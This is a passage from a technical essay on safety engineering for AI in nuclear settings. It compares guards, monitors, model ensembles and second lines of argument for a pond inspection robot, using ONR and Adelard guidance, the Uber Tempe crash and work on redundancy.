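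Adelard also describes guards that limit what the AI can command, such as a maximum output value or a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow. If every command within the limit is safe, no failure of the AI can cause the hazard. But a random number generator would be just as safe inside the same limit, so the operator still has to show that the AI does something useful and does it better than conventional equipment.

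Tighter limits also make the AI less useful. A fence one metre from the pond wall would prevent collisions with the wall, but the robot could not map the last metre.

### Monitors and self-monitoring

A monitor may check the AI's operating conditions, internal state or output for signs of trouble. If it finds any, it starts a recovery, which for the robot means stopping.

For the pond, a conventional instrument could measure how cloudy the water is and stop the robot when the camera cannot see far enough. Detecting pictures unlike those in the training set is harder. A monitor that does this has to learn what is normal from the same pictures, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily. The operator might do better to accept narrower working limits that ordinary instruments can check.

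Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. This self-monitoring may catch some errors, but it is not a separate measure, because the scores usually come from the same training as the answers. For the same reason, Adelard warns operators not to treat the scores as probabilities, such as by reading 0.99 as a 1% chance of error, or use them in reliability calculations. A classifier trained without examples of algae-covered walls might report one as open water with a score of 0.99.

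A monitor on the output can reject a command that breaks a fixed rule, such as a speed limit, but it will not detect a wrong answer that leads to a permitted command. The pond robot's timer and runtime monitors have the same limitation.

### Pairing one model with another

Some AI outputs are so complex that only another AI component can check them. The easiest way to make another component is to retrain the same kind of model with the pictures in a different order or with a different selection of pictures. Engineers can combine several models in an ensemble, which takes a vote or an average of their answers. Adelard accepts that this may provide some diversity, but calls the effect unpredictable and says that each version needs its own tests. The versions would still share any gaps in the requirements and any mistakes in the training data.

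The next table gives invented examples of how two models at the pond could fail together.

| What the models share | How both could fail | What might reduce the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | No picture shows a wall covered in algae, so neither model recognises one | Pictures that separate teams collect at different sites |
| Labels | The people labelling the pictures treated loose cables as background, so both models ignore them | Separate labelling teams with separately written instructions |
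| Hard cases | Glare hides the edge of a container in any photograph | A sensor that does not use light |

Errors in shared labels are especially troublesome because testing can hide them. Engineers often split one collection of labelled pictures into training and test sets. If the labels treat cables as background in both sets, a model that ignores a cable will be scored as correct. Two such models would also agree with each other, which an operator might find reassuring.

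Separate pictures and labels would not help with glare, because the photograph lacks the necessary information. Eckhardt and Lee described the same problem for conventional programs, where some demands are difficult for everyone. A different sensor provides new information. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) quotes a related conclusion from ONR's 2023 trial, that a system using several streams of data is less sensitive to small changes in any one of them.

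An operator can measure how often two models miss the same obstacles by running both on the same pictures, as Knight and Leveson did with programs. Suppose each model misses 200 obstacles out of 10,000. If the misses were independent, the models would share about four (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02). Suppose instead that they share 100 misses. That is 25 times the number expected under independence, but the second model still catches half of the obstacles the first misses. The pair's miss rate would be 1%, compared with 2% for one model and 0.04% under independence.

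A measurement like this is more useful than a general assurance that the models are different, but it applies only to the pictures in the test, and wrong labels would make the overlap look smaller than it was. The 1% figure would support a modest claim for the pair. Claiming 0.04% would mean assuming the models fail independently, which the test had disproved.

Two models may work better as a diverse pair if one is much simpler. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) gives the example of a deep neural network that makes decisions and a decision tree or set of rules that can veto unsafe ones. Engineers can read a small decision tree and analyse what it will do. But the veto would be of little use if the tree relied on the neural network to locate obstacles, so the pond robot's tree would need its own sensor data.

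### Three trial cases from the nuclear industry

ONR's 2026 report describes a seven-month trial in which regulators and four nuclear companies worked through possible safety arguments for AI that interprets images. The models learned from labelled examples and did not change after training. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and ONR said when publishing it that an independent team would decide on any real application. The cases show how easily an operator could overestimate the value of a second component.

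In the first case, one AI component would detect defects in radiographs of welds, and another would classify which of them needed action. The target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. The two components do different jobs in sequence, so the second cannot recover a defect that the first has missed, and it can wrongly dismiss one that the first has found. To reach 90% overall, each would have to be right about 95% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90).

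A radiographer would check only a sample of the films that the AI had cleared. Suppose there were 1,000 defects needing action and the AI missed 100 of them. If the radiographer examined a tenth of the cleared films and found 90% of the defects on them, this check would catch about nine of the missed defects and leave 91 undetected. Sampling could show that the AI was getting worse, but it would not protect most individual welds.

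A radiographer who examined every film might reduce the 100 missed defects to ten, if human and AI misses were independent. Both would probably struggle with a faint defect on a poor film, so the real number could be higher. Full examination would also lose much of the time saved by using AI. ONR roughly estimates the benefit to a typical new-build project at £20 million, so the cost of a full second check could matter in an ALARP argument.

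Another case is sorting radioactive waste. AI would pick out particular items in place of a person, and a conventional gamma detector would then measure their radioactivity. A camera and a gamma detector work on different principles, so combining them is promising. But the AI currently detects only about 80% of the items, and in ONR's description the detector checks the items that the AI has identified. The detector could correct a false identification, but it would not find the roughly 20% of items that the AI misses. To catch those, the operator would have to pass all the waste through the detector or keep a person in the process. The existing manual process has put no items in the wrong waste category, and the companies want to keep that record.

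The third proposal would use video to estimate how runny a sample of sludge is, so that an operator can decide how full to make a storage skip. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two out of every three drops correctly. Suppose the AI is wrong about 10% of drops and the operator accepts the majority answer from three. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If the errors all come from a type of sludge that was absent from training, the AI will misjudge all three drops of that sludge, and the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. The developers will probably train the model on substitute materials in a test rig, so they would need to use real sludge to check for this problem.

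### Where the nuclear bodies expect a second measure

Adelard's route map divides uses of AI by their effect on safety and by how easily other equipment can limit them.

| Use of AI | Whether the AI may stand alone | What else Adelard expects |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effect on safety functions, such as predicting when a part needs maintenance | Yes, if the operator shows that it cannot interfere with them | Attention to indirect effects, such as loss of skills |
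| Safety-related and readily limited | No | Guards and monitors, or a conventional system or an operator as backup |
| Safety-related and hard to limit | Possibly, if failure would do little harm or the system has a safe state | A simpler model with a veto, where practicable |
| Safety-critical | Only with tight constraints, if its use is ALARP | Restrictions on design and use, including effective human supervision |

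The pond robot's classifier would be easy to limit, because the robot also has a conventional sensor and could have a guard. A robot that relied on the classifier alone would be harder to justify, although it would still have a safe state and the dose from a collision would be low.

Adelard also treats an AI failure as more serious if nobody is likely to notice it. For example, when the AI has a significant effect on a safety function, the risk is medium if failures are detectable and high if they are not. Adelard leaves the frequency of failure out of this scheme because it may be hard to determine. That is reasonable for early screening, but an operator cannot complete an ALARP calculation without some estimate of frequency.

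ONR is less specific about categories. It says the wider system often needs protection in case the AI fails, and asks operators to consider whether another layer of defence exists. Where uncertainty is significant at first, it recommends stricter controls, some of which the operator may remove as experience grows. An operator might therefore start with two measures and later justify keeping only one.

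How quickly experience accumulates depends on the application. A sorting machine may handle thousands of items in a week, so its operator could soon learn how often the AI and the gamma detector disagreed. The pond robot is expected to face only two collision demands a year. Ten years without a failure would provide 20 demands, too few to support even a pfd of 10⁻¹ at 95% confidence, so such a record would be a poor reason for removing the guard.

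*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a mock safety case for AI that monitors live power plant data for anomalies. Participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project developed the case and examined it over two workshops. They addressed making the AI explain its answers, a popular alternative to adding a second measure.

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants found explanations essential for supporting a safety justification, but not sufficient alone where the safety implications were high. Defence in depth remained "foundational". An explanation may help a person find an error, but it doesn't stop the plant from acting on it. The finding doesn't rule out relying on AI alone in less important uses, provided it can show its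 reasoning in a form that others can measure and audit.

Adelard is more pessimistic and thinks current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced an answer. On either view, the operator of a high-hazard plant needs protection that works even when the AI's explanation is wrong.

None of these bodies sets a new dose or pfd at which a measure that uses AI needs a second one, so the operator has to apply ONR's existing rules. For a frequent fault with a high enough dose, those rules generally call for two diverse systems that work on different principles. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures would be unlikely to qualify.

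### How to count ensembles in an ALARP argument

Adelard expects an ALARP argument for a system containing AI to rest on one or more of three claims: the system can tolerate the AI's failures, other components prevent those failures from causing harm, and the AI removes greater risks than it creates. An ensemble does not make failures harmless, and its extra models can support the second claim only to the extent that they catch one another's errors.

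The simplest approach is to treat an ensemble as a single component and test it as a whole. If it handles 300 realistic demands without failing, the operator can support a pfd of 10⁻², whether or not the ensemble's members tend to fail together. The operator should not multiply the members' individual pfds unless it has measured how often their failures coincide. Adelard still lists ensembles as a research topic, so an operator could not easily present one as relevant good practice.

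The operator also has to allow for doubt about the test. Suppose it is 90% sure that a classifier misses one obstacle in 100, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the test pictures were unrepresentative and the true figure is one in five. The average pfd is then:

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.029

Allowing for a modest doubt about the training pictures has almost tripled the expected number of failures. Training more models on the same pictures would do little to remove that doubt. A conventional sensor or a guard would reduce both the chance of a collision and how much the doubt matters.

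The benefit may still be small in money. If the classifier has a pfd of 0.029 and faces two demands a year, and each collision does the £200 of harm used earlier, a disproportion factor of three would justify spending up to about £35 a year on another measure to protect the worker. But if recovering the robot cost £10,000, the same collisions would cost the operator about £580 a year, which might justify the guard commercially.

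The third type of claim compares the whole system with the alternatives. A robot may keep workers away from the pond, and that benefit could outweigh the risk of an occasional collision. But Adelard warns that this argument is harder to make if a conventional system could do the task adequately and reliably. The pond robot's operator could use AI to identify the stored material, where it offers a clear advantage, and base the safety claim on the conventional sensor.

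### Layers around general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models also rely on several layers of protection, but they work under different laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), relates the company's safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models that it uses internally. A British nuclear operator that used one of these models would still have to reduce the resulting risks to ALARP under British law.

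*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced models as nascent. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short Bloomberg report from December, describes the company's strategy as a "layered safety stack" that includes training models to respond safely to harmful requests. The report gives no figures for how often the layers fail together.

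Combining the reliabilities of two layers would require figures for how often they fail together. Suppose a model wrongly answers one harmful request in 100, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 100. If the failures were independent, harmful answers would get through for one harmful request in 10,000. But if the developer built the filter from the same model, or trained both on the same examples, an unfamiliar kind of request might defeat both, and the combined failure rate could be close to one in 100.

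Demands also arise differently for the two systems, because a person seeking a harmful answer can keep changing the request, while a pond wall does not move to where the robot's sensors are weak. An average failure rate measured in ordinary use could therefore be much too low, even if the developer had measured the overlap between its layers correctly.

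## How a second measure can add risk

A second measure can cause accidents as well as prevent them. ALARP concerns the risk that remains once the measure is in place, so any hazard the measure creates counts against it. ONR expects operators to consider nuclear, radiological and conventional risks together, and to look at each group of workers and the public. It gives spurious activation, in which a measure acts when nothing is wrong, as an example of a new risk. An operator has no reason to fit a measure that adds more risk than it removes, even if it costs nothing.

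### False activation

If either of two channels can stop the robot, a fault in either can also stop it needlessly, so two channels produce about twice as many false stops as one. Requiring a stop signal from both almost eliminates false stops, but the robot then stops for a real obstacle only if both channels work. A common compromise is to fit three channels and stop the robot when any two signal a stop.

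The table assumes that each channel misses one demand in 100 and gives a false signal once every two years, that the channels fail independently, and that the operator clears a false signal within a day. Shared causes of failure would make the smallest figures much larger.

| Channels needed to stop the robot | Pfd | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10⁻² | One in 2 years |
| Either of two | 10⁻⁴ | One a year |
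| Both of two | 2 × 10⁻² | One in about 730 years |
| Any two of three | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | One in about 240 years |
| Any one of four, as in the guard | 10⁻⁸ | Two a year |

ONR gives the example of pressure-relief valves. Extra valves make it more likely that at least one will open when the pressure is too high, but also that one will open when it should not. ONR suggests using different types of valve, but each can still open when not needed.

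The harm from a false activation depends on how safe the "safe state" is. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind. The pond robot can stop without danger, but somebody has to get it moving again. If a worker has to go to the poolside to do that, they receive a radiation dose because of the false activation.

### Conflict and complexity

Two measures can both work as designed and still cause an accident. In Anderson and Dennis's design, the controller steers away from an obstacle, while the guard cuts the power. Suppose a whisker brushes the wall while the robot is turning. The guard stops both propellers, and the robot drifts into a fuel container that it would have missed if it had finished the turn.

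Engineers can overlook such conflicts because they usually search for failures. ONR warns that one system can harm another by operating wrongly without having failed, and that a conventional analysis of dependent failures may miss this. An assessor therefore also has to examine combinations of correct actions, such as the guard restoring power while the software still holds an old steering command. The designer can resolve many conflicts by specifying which measure has priority.

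The solution may introduce its own faults. If the guard signals the controller to stop steering, a false signal could disable the controller when the guard has not acted. One fault can then affect both measures, which were previously separate.

### Maintenance

A technician who tests the whiskers has to handle a robot that has been in contaminated water. If each test gives a dose of 0.01 mSv, testing every three months adds 0.04 mSv a year and testing every month adds 0.12 mSv. Testing less often reduces the dose but leaves hidden faults in place for longer.

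Maintenance also takes equipment out of service. ONR expects enough of it to remain available to perform the safety function, or the operator to put the plant in a safe state. At the pond, that could mean leaving the robot switched off. If the safety case requires both measures, and each is out of service 5% of the time, never at the same time, the robot is unavailable 10% of the time. An operator who is behind schedule may be tempted to run it with only one measure working.

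### Relying on the other layer

Operators may also disable a guard that keeps stopping the robot needlessly. If the guard rarely acts, operators may instead trust it and drive the robot faster or closer to the wall, and designers may put less effort into navigation.

The extra demands can cancel some or all of the benefit. Suppose the controller alone has a pfd of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁵ because the two measures share parts. Demands would have to rise from two a year to 60 before there were as many collisions with the pair as with the controller alone. But if the second measure only halved the pfd, twice as many demands would cancel the whole benefit.

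### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

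Volvo had equipped the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both were active when a person drove and switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were therefore likely to misinterpret signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritise between the two companies' systems if both sent braking commands. Leaving Volvo's features on alongside Uber's system could therefore have created new hazards.

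The remaining measures were Uber's system and the operator in the driver's seat. Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

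Uber had designed the system to withhold braking for the next second because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. The concern was understandable, since in 25 of 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the car, although NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking. But the system gave the operator no alert when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. By the end of the delay, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact.

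The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down for about five seconds, looked up about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. Uber had put a second person in each car until the previous autumn, but stopped after fitting a tablet that simplified record-keeping.

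Uber relied on the operator in emergencies, while the operator was apparently relying on the software to drive. The NTSB calls the operator's inattention a typical effect of automation complacency and cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. A more reliable first layer can therefore make a human second layer less reliable.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the result does not show how the braking would have performed with interference from Uber's radars. Closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, provided some independent support. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly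 before hitting it.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of protection against their complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB also concluded that Uber had increased the risk by removing the second operator and by switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them.

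When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's functions on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide when each system's braking command had priority. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, brought back the second operator and installed a camera to detect inattention. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph it had allowed before.

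The two systems did conflict, but engineers could fix the problem. Before the crash, Uber had avoided it by removing a layer of protection, without strengthening the remaining layers enough to compensate.

### Sagan's argument

Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding redundancy can backfire. He was responding to calls for more security officers at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He identified three problems. In common-mode error, one failure defeats the whole force, for example because a new recruit is secretly helping the attackers. In social shirking, each officer makes less effort because others are present. In overcompensation, people take greater risks because they feel better protected.

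Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, compared three models of shirking that differ in the strength of the effect. In Sagan's model, a lone officer has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added colleague lowers every officer's individual chance by 15 percentage points. In the other two, each addition lowers the individual chance by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one officer succeeds, if their successes are otherwise independent.

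| Officers | Lose 15 percentage points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's model, adding a third officer makes the force slightly worse, and adding a sixth makes it useless. Bunn thought such a collapse less plausible because many sites employ large forces, but he had no public data to show which curve was right. He proposed measuring how forces of different sizes perform in mock attacks.

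Bunn treated Sagan's argument as a warning to plan the force carefully, and noted that Sagan had not recommended against adding officers. A larger force can also make some protections possible, such as requiring two officers to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security.

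Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In the simulation, common-mode error could make adding officers counterproductive, and shirking made the effect worse. Overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire.

Only people shirk, so at the pond this part of Sagan's argument applies mainly to those who design and operate the robot. Bunn's reply also applies to machines. Uber reduced the risk by changing how the two systems worked together, which was better than switching one of them off.

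### Comparing the harm added with the harm prevented

To decide whether a second measure helps, an assessor can list the hazards it would create, estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do, and compare the total with the harm the measure would prevent:

harm prevented = demands per year × pfd of the first measure × share of its failures that the second would catch × harm per accident

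harm added = sum of (frequency of each new hazard × harm it causes)

The third term in the first formula allows for shared failures.

Suppose the operator wants to add the guard to the controller. The guard causes two false stops a year, and a worker receives 0.05 mSv while recovering the robot each time. Four tests a year add 0.01 mSv each. Once in 100 years, the guard interrupts a turn and causes a 2 mSv collision. With these invented figures, the guard adds 0.16 mSv a year. The next table is based on two collision demands a year, 2 mSv per collision and a guard that catches 90% of the controller's failures.

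| Existing protection | Dose the guard prevents each year | Dose the guard adds each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 mSv | 0.14 mSv |
| Controller with a pfd of 10⁻¹ | 0.36 mSv | 0.16 mSv |
| Controller with a pfd of 10⁻² | 0.036 mSv | 0.16 mSv |
| Controller as claimed, 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 mSv | 0.16 mSv |

The guard is clearly worth having as the only measure, but as a second measure it reduces the total dose only if the controller fails more than about once in 22 demands. If the controller is as reliable as Anderson claims, the guard adds roughly 150 times as much dose as it prevents.

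The operator should try to improve the design before rejecting the guard. If staff could restart the robot remotely and test the whiskers without receiving a dose, the guard would add only the 0.02 mSv from interrupted turns. It would then be worth adding to a controller with a pfd of 10⁻². A priority rule that prevented the interrupted turns would remove that dose too.

An operator can count false stops and measure the dose from each test, but the controller's pfd is only a judgement. An assessor who doubts it should repeat the comparison with a higher pfd. If a collision could also harm the public, the assessor should list doses to workers and the public separately, since a single total would not show that recovery staff receive a small, predictable dose to protect people outside the site from a much larger one.

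## Two measures compared with two lines of evidence for one measure

An operator who doubts the controller's pfd can add the guard, so that the robot still stops if the controller fails, or gather more evidence that the controller works. Adding a second device lowers the chance of a collision, while adding a second line of argument, or argument leg, lowers the chance that the operator's claim about the controller is mistaken. The two responses look almost the same in a tree of claims, because each puts two branches under one claim.

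### What each does for the robot

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the controller's pfd is 3 × 10⁻⁴, as Anderson claims, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 10⁻¹ because the engineers misunderstood something about the pond. The average pfd is then:

(0.9 × 0.0003) + (0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0103

The doubt accounts for 97% of the failures the assessor should expect. The table compares ways of dealing with it, using invented figures for the doubts and a rate of two demands a year. It uses an ordinary pfd of 10⁻² for the guard instead of Anderson's 10⁻⁴, and assumes that the two devices fail independently and that doubts about them are unrelated.

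| What the operator has | Average pfd | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, 10% doubt | 0.0103 | 0.021 |
| Controller, with another argument leg that cuts the doubt to 1% | 0.0013 | 0.0026 |
| Controller, no doubt at all | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Controller, 10% doubt, plus the guard | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| The same pair, with a 10% chance that the whiskers are too short to work | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |

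More evidence about the controller cannot bring the expected rate below 0.0006 a year, because a controller exactly as good as Anderson claims still fails three times in 10,000. Adding the guard can bring the rate below that. But the guard needs evidence too, because a modest doubt about the whiskers makes the pair 11 times worse (last row).

Evidence alone also does not change the robot. If the controller's true pfd is 10⁻¹, a favourable report will not prevent any collisions. Tests and analysis prevent accidents only when they expose a fault and somebody then corrects it or keeps the robot out of the water.

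Some weaknesses remain however good the evidence of quality is. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors to give no credit to a safety system that could fail through the same fault it protects against, unless the operator shows that the shared parts cannot stop it working. The controller has this weakness because it is part of the robot's control system. A better proof of its steering rules would not separate it from the navigation whose errors it has to correct. ONR also advises operators not to rely on software alone when they need a pfd below 10⁻⁴.

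### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

British nuclear practice calls for two argument legs whenever safety depends heavily on software. Engineers can estimate a relay's reliability from records of how relays wear out, but there is no comparable record of undiscovered mistakes in software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) therefore limits the claim for a computer-based system to a pfd of about 0.3 unless the operator can use the two legs to justify a lower figure. Even then, ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the lowest pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system.

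The production excellence leg shows that the developers built the system well. In the other leg, independent confidence-building, other people examine the finished product.

| | Production excellence | Independent confidence-building |
|---|---|---|
| People | The developers, and testers who did not design the system | A team independent of the supplier |
| Timing | From the first specification to commissioning on site | Normally after the developers have finished their own checks |
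| Evidence | Use of accepted software standards, a quality management system, tests of every function and a demonstration on site | Analysis of the final software, checks on how the developers designed and produced it, and a review of the whole testing programme |
| Example for the controller | Records of how programmers turned the requirements into steering rules | Another team's analysis of the finished rules with a different tool |

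Anderson and Dennis expect that engineers will be able to provide both lines of evidence for the robot's collision sensor and for the equations that control its motion, because the sensor and the equations use conventional software.

ONR highly recommends statistical testing, in which engineers run the system through a large random sample of realistic demands. These tests may form part of either leg. Showing a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. At the same confidence, Anderson's figure of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the controller would take about 15,000 demands, or about 11 days in the test tank imagined earlier at one demand a minute.

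If production excellence falls short, the operator has to carry out compensating activities that address the particular weakness. For example, if the programmers kept no record of reviewing one another's code, a reviewer might check the code with an analysis tool. The operator could not also count that work as independent confidence-building, so the independent team would need a different technique, or at least a different tool.

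In its assessment of a proposed reactor's control systems, ONR reports that the company behind the design found "significant shortfalls" in the production excellence of the FirmSys platform against Class 1 requirements. The company drew up a programme of work to address them. The design also had a secondary protection system on a hardware-based platform, which ONR judged adequately diverse. That system would still provide protection if the programme fell short, but the company still had to do the work.

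If the independent team in the other leg finds many faults, they suggest that the developers' process was poor. ONR therefore expects the operator to correct the faults, re-examine the process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is sound.

### Alternative and joint support

Two lines of evidence can give a claim alternative support, where either would be enough to establish it, or joint support, where each covers part of the claim and the operator needs both. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, give the example of a system that is fit for use because it has passed its tests and because engineers have formally verified it. They treat this as alternative support, since someone who distrusted the tests could still rely on the verification. An argument that a system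 is safe because its designers have dealt with each hazard needs joint support, which Guiochet and colleagues call "complementary", since one neglected hazard would make the claim false.

Suppose an assessor has a 5% doubt about one leg and a 10% doubt about another, where doubt means the chance that the leg fails to establish what it should. Alternative support fails only if both legs are unsound, whereas joint support fails if either leg is unsound.

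| How the doubts are related | Doubt left with alternative support | Doubt left with joint support |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| They overlap completely | 5% | 10% |
| They never come true together | 0% | 15% |

Under alternative support, the remaining doubt is ten times smaller if the two legs' doubts are independent than if they overlap completely. A shared assumption can remove most of that reduction. If 4 percentage points of each doubt come from the possibility that the same requirement is wrong, the remaining doubt is about 4.1%, eight times what it would be with independent legs.

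The controller has such an assumption, because its program and the model used to check it come from the same written requirements. Testers would probably use the same requirements to decide what counts as a pass. If the requirements are for the robot to turn half a metre from a wall, but it needs a metre in a current, the proof will succeed and the robot will pass every test.

A tree of claims does not always make clear which type of support the author intends. One branch might show that the sensor detects walls and another that the software turns the robot away, and the robot needs both to avoid a wall. If the doubts about the two branches are 10% and 5%, an assessor who mistook them for alternatives would multiply the doubts to get 0.5%, when the doubt that both claims hold could be anything from 10% to 15%.

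ONR's two legs fit neither type exactly. A stronger leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, as with alternative support, but ONR wants both to be sound. *Safety Justification Frameworks*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, offers a reason. Following good development standards makes the evidence of a system's behaviour more trustworthy, even though it doesn't directly prove that the system behaves correctly. For example, it gives grounds to believe that engineers tested the right version and recorded the results properly. A failure of production excellence can therefore make test results less trustworthy, even if they look excellent by themselves.

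### Why more evidence of the same kind stops helping

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) aims to explain what a second leg of an argument protects against. Every leg combines evidence with assumptions, and either may be weak. An operator can strengthen weak evidence by collecting more, but that doesn't correct a false assumption.

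In their example, a system passes 4,603 tests without failing, which gives 99% confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻³. That confidence depends on the tests being truly representative of real demands. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever this assumption is false, then:

doubt in the claim ≤ (doubt from the tests × chance that the assumption is true) + chance that the assumption is false

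With a 1% doubt from the tests and a 1% doubt about the assumption, the total doubt is (0.01 × 0.99) + 0.01, or about 2%, which is double the doubt from the tests alone. If the engineers run another 4,603 tests, the total falls to about 1.01%, but further testing cannot take it below the 1% doubt about the assumption.

A formal proof leaves no statistical uncertainty, but the specification behind it may be wrong. Tests judged against the engineers' original requirements can reveal such a mistake, while the proof covers situations that the tests never reached. Combining the two lines of evidence therefore gives more confidence than doubling the amount of either one.

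It is difficult to say how much more confidence a second leg gives. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if each gives 90% confidence alone and the two together give 99%. They doubt that real arguments often meet this standard. For instance, one failure in the testing leg would refute the proof leg's claim that the software is free of faults. In theory, two legs could give more confidence than independent ones if someone knew the weaknesses of one and designed the other to avoid them.

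They also point out that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, despite repeating one another's experiments and reviewing one another's papers. Engineers judging a new robot have much less scrutiny to rely on.

The evidence can also be very expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that assuring the safety of about 20,000 lines of code for the RER railway in Paris took 100 person-years. An operator comparing options under ALARP should therefore include the cost of proving each one. A guard made of a few switches and relays may be cheaper than another leg of argument for the controller, even if the guard costs more than a software change.

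### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a mathematical model of a two-leg argument that combines testing with formal verification. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each one's probabilities depend on those that feed into it. Its six quantities are:

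- the system's true pfd
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the verification succeeds
- whether the test oracle, the means of judging each test result, is correct
- whether the tests show any failures
- whether the assessor accepts the claim

The model links the specification to the oracle because a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other more likely. Littlewood and Wright concentrate on the case in which the verification succeeds and no test fails. They note that the British nuclear industry would not accept a system that had failed during testing, regardless of the statistics.

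In one reasonably plausible example, adding a second leg removes two-thirds of the doubt that remained with one. But an entirely favourable second leg can sometimes leave the assessor less confident than before. Rushby explains in *Hugin Intro* that, in some versions of the model, more success in testing lowers confidence in the system because it raises doubts about the oracle.

In an invented example, an assessor wants to know whether the controller's pfd is below 10⁻³ and is 90% sure that its requirements are right. If the requirements are right, the oracle works and the pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁴, which meets the claim. If they are wrong, the controller does not meet the claim, but the oracle contains the same mistake and marks every test as passed.

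| Tests passed without a failure | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 4,603 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

A controller with a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴ should fail about five times in 10,000 tests. If the tests report no failures, the more likely explanation is that the oracle cannot detect them, and in this example the oracle is bad only when the controller is also bad.

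The effect occurs only if even an acceptable system has some chance of failing a test, the oracle can miss failures, and a faulty oracle is a sign of a faulty system. In the example, each further test without a failure then lowers confidence a little more. According to Rushby, the paradox disappears when one leg is an idealised verification that establishes perfection. In the example, a controller that was perfect whenever its requirements were right would be expected to pass all 10,000 tests, so confidence would stay at 90%. It would not rise, because an oracle with the same mistake as the controller can never expose that mistake.

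The example is deliberately extreme, since it allows no chance that the controller is better than 5 × 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Wright do not say whether such results arise when experts judge real systems. Even so, the testers at the pond should measure the distance between the robot and the wall with separate instruments, and ask people who did not write the requirements what distance is safe.

### Whether to put numbers on an argument

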